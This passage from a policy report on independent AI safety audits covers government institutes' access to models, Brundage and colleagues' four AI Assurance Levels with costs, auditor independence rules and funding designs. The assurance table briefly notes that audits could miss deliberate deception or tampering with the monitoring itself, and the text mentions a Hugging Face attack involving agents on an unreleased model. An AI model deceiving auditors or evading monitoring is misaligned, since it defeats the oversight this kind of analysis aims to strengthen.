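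Developers give the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to unreleased models by agreement. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither has a general legal right to inspect such models. In 2024, the British government said it wanted to put its institute on a "statutory footing", but no law doing so appears to have passed by early December 2026.

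Neither institute needs a developer's money, but both still need developers to give them access to new models. A developer could respond to a damaging report by providing its next model late or not at all.

A law could solve that problem, but not the government's own conflicts of interest. In 2025, the US administration refocused its center on national security, including possible foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. That is reasonable work for a government, but the shift shows how quickly politicians can change what an institute looks for. An institute may also be reluctant to criticise a model that its own government uses or a company whose investment ministers want to attract.

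### The four AI Assurance Levels

All these designs need a way to describe how much an inspection can prove. The table lists what Brundage and colleagues require at each of their four AI Assurance Levels, along with their own rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the audit could still miss | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a version without safety classifiers and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
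| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments and repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
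| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced visits and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules.

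The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could still have missed the risk from that model.

#### Rules on shares and fees

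Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company being audited. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI companies and cannot easily sell their shares. The paper leaves open what to do about shares held indirectly through an investment fund.

The fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor should keep its audits separate from any consulting. No single client should provide a large part of an audit firm's income. In other industries, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of yearly fees, but the paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. A firm with $5 million in yearly fees, for example, would exceed a 15% limit with a single $1 million audit.

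METR charges no fees, so a limit on fees would not make it less dependent on developers. At level 3, the paper requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. It doesn't recommend a particular source, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Its funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of AI developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Fathom favours licensed verifiers, and an insurance business could gain from more audits, so it is somewhat reassuring that the paper does not pick a payment model.

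#### How far current practice reaches

METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI go beyond level 1 and include parts of level 2, but neither clearly meets the whole level 2 standard on its published terms. Apollo's work covers only one kind of risk, and OpenAI controls the interviews. METR's work comes closer, but Anthropic doesn't say in its description whether METR will repeat internal tests or check that the models it examines are the ones customers use.

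Level 3 is still not achievable, partly for technical reasons. It also requires that inspectors have the authority to examine anything and be paid by an outside source, and no developer has publicly agreed to both.

### What each design would change

The table shows which of the five forms of dependence (access to the model, internal information, permission to publish, money and an invitation to return) each design would remove.

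| Design | Who chooses and pays the inspector | Dependence removed | Dependence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier hired by the developer | The developer | None, unless the licensing law adds rights to access or publication | All five |
| Licensed verifier under the November 2026 design | A neutral administrator, using compulsory fees | Money and the return invitation; much of the developer's control over access, information and publication | Secrets that the arbitrator lets the developer keep; new dependence on the administrator |
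| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, using the developer's premiums | The auditor's need for the developer's money and invitation; some of the developer's control over access and information, since the insurer can refuse cover | Publication, unless the law requires disclosure; the insurer's wish to keep its customer |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund, using companies' contributions | Direct payment and the choice of assessor | Access, information and publication; the fund's need for further contributions |
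| Government institute working by agreement | The government, using taxes | Money | Access, information and the return invitation; publication, where the agreement restricts it |
| Government institute with legal powers | The government, using taxes | Money, access, information and the return invitation | Publication, if the law protects the developer's secrets; new dependence on the government's priorities |
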